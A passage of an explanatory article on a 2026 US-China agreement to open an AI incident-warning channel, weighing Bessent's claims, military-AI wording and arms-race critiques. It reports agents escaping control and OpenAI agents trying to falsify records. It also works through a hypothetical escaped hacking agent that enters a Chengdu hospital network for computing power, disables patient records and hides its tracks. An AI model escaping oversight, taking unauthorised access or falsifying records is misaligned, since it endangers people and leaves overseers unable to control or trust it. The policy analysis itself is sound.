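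The Chinese account is less specific. The state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi proposed to Trump that the two countries work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The quoted words do not mention armed forces. A longer account in 24 Chasa's *Доналд Тръмп*, a Bulgarian article, is similar and reports that Trump wanted more cooperation on AI, energy and farm products, but it does not mention military AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese summary also includes a joint pledge to cooperate more on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own summary.

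Bessent may have accurately described a conversation that neither side chose to write down, or he may have made a general remark about human control sound firmer than it was. He had some reason to do the latter, because he had no specific results to report from the trade talks.

Beijing is willing to address military AI in writing. Later in November, China and the Netherlands issued a joint statement supporting international governance of its use, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. But supporting governance in general commits the Chinese army to very little, and it does not show whether Beijing would sign Bessent's sentence.

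His wording is also ambiguous. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a sailor might react too slowly. A rule about "any" military decision would seem to forbid this, while one about "major" actions might allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human participation is enough. Neither has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

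Human involvement may provide little control in combat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before an opponent. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the AI's recommendations. An officer with ten seconds to approve a target may not have time to judge whether it is a missile launcher or a bus. Liao wants both countries to work through concrete scenarios before a mistake kills people. The 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons covered a much narrower decision, but at least each government recorded it in its own published summary of the meeting.

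### How far the incidents caused the agreement

Bessent's remarks before the White House summit are the best evidence that the summer's incidents mattered. According to Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026), he said the two sides had discussed a formal mechanism for communicating about risks, including uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. The first risk closely matches the Hugging Face breach, but the second is a poor match for the Claude espionage case, which Anthropic blamed on the Chinese state.

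The final texts do not mention any incident. AI is seventh of the eight items on China's list.

On 28 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described the dialogue as part of a stable relationship between the two countries, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He also said the United Nations should remain the main forum for governing AI.

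Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026 and needed something to announce at each, which gave them another reason to agree on a channel. They also wanted to protect a trade truce and a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told The Straits Times that farm trade was easier to advance than AI or chip controls. A channel with no agreed terms avoids most of that difficulty because it requires almost nothing of either government until one of them uses it.

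Each president also had his own reasons for agreeing to talks. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve AI talks. The economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argued after Shenzhen that good relations with Trump may be Xi's best protection against further chip controls.

The presidents announced no channel in May, the breach came in July, and they announced a channel in September. The breach may have changed their minds, but officials also needed time to prepare an agreement, so the timing alone doesn't show that the breach led to it. American and Chinese officials had held AI talks in 2024 without an accident to prompt them, so the dialogue might well have happened anyway. The incidents more probably explain why the two governments added a channel for warnings, which the 2024 talks had not produced.

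### An escaped agent in a hospital network

Chan told VOA that the two governments would probably concentrate on accidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an unintended AI cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Suppose an American developer is testing an agent's hacking skills. The agent escapes and enters the network of a hospital in Chengdu, China, to find computing power. It disables the patient records, and the hospital starts turning ambulances away.

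The hospital notices within minutes and, under Chinese rules, must report within hours. Investigators find an intruder that came from American servers and tried to hide its tracks. OpenAI's agents also tried to falsify records in July, so concealment does not prove that a person planned the attack. But it will look to the investigators like the work of a foreign intelligence service.

The developer may not yet know that its own agent is behind the attack. If it took as long to find out as OpenAI did in July, Washington could not warn Beijing until the ninth day. By then, Chinese officials would have spent over a week deciding how to respond to what looked like an American attack on a hospital. Better monitoring inside the laboratory would shorten that delay more than any hotline could.

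Once the developer knows, it has to tell the right people. California's law could require a warning within 24 hours if lives are in danger, but the company may see only a list of network addresses and not realise that one belongs to a hospital. No general federal law requires it to notify the federal government. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, suggests that technical staff at existing AI safety institutions or new regulators could run the channel. In the United States, the obvious candidate is CAISI, the government's testing centre, which has the expertise. But CAISI belongs to the department that enforces the chip controls, which might make Beijing wary of its messages.

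American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Under that rule, Washington could send a warning before any patient was in danger. Chan's emphasis on serious harm would mean fewer warnings, but they might come too late. If a tenth of the 100 or more organisations that OpenAI had alerted by late October had been Chinese, Triolo's trigger would have required about ten warnings for OpenAI alone. Officials who receive many minor alerts may overlook a grave one. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders, though an incident at a hospital might fall just below that level.

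The warning itself could arouse suspicion, because a government whose deliberate attack went wrong might also say "our agent did it by accident." Promising to stop the agent proves little, because if the intrusion then ends, Beijing learns only that somebody in America could control the agent.

More convincing evidence would be information a real attacker would not want to give up, such as a list of every machine the agent entered, the passwords it took and any hidden way back in. Chinese engineers could check the list against their own records and lock the agent out. But the developer can supply a full list only if its records are complete. It may also hesitate to describe the software flaw the agent used, because Chinese hackers could use it against American hospitals. Triolo says whether the channel lasts will depend on how it protects sensitive information.

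Finally, Beijing needs to reply, but neither September text requires even an acknowledgement. If the duty officer has to wait for senior leaders before acknowledging the message, Washington may take the silence as a sign that Beijing is preparing to retaliate and put its own networks on alert. Meanwhile, Chinese investigators may break into American servers to trace the agent, and American defenders could easily mistake this for a counter-attack.

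The same accident could be harder to handle if the countries were reversed. If a Chinese laboratory's agent disabled a hospital in Ohio, Chinese reporting rules might not require the laboratory to tell anyone. American officials might use the channel to ask whether China was responsible, and Chinese officials might truthfully answer that they knew of no such agent. If investigators later traced the agent to a Chinese laboratory, that answer would look like a lie. Officials therefore need a way to say "we don't know yet" through the channel, and each government needs a way to find out whether a laboratory in its country was responsible.

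### Does the channel change anything about the race?

Critics can reasonably say that the agreement does not change the race. Neither text limits training runs, chips or releases. Six days after Bessent's speech, Washington restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. After Shenzhen, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Before that restriction, China Daily's *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had already accused Washington of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports.

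The dispute continued on 4 December, when Guo warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs*. By then, Alibaba and Tencent had told investors that Chinese laboratories would need to rely more on domestic chips. A warning channel could encourage haste if officials believed that a quick message would contain the damage from any accident.

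The reply to these critics is that the channel is meant instead to stop an accident from becoming a confrontation, a danger that grows if both countries keep racing. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, accepts much of the critics' case. He thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is near enough to the United States to believe it can catch up. But he also thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future, so the channel does not seem to be replacing a stronger agreement that was within reach.

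Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thinks the most realistic goal is a conversation about how each country understands the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Such a conversation could matter because if American and Chinese laboratories report similar escapes, both governments may conclude that racing is more dangerous than they had thought. In the two-player models, that makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. But news of accidents could also persuade each government that the other is careless and cannot be trusted to hold back.

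Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but she thought even a modest agreement could support later cooperation. One such agreement would be to name the people at each end of the channel and test it, which would not require either side to make concessions on chips. Trump and Xi will have another chance to agree on this in Miami in mid-December, though they also have to deal with unfinished tariff cuts and a truce that expires less than four weeks later.
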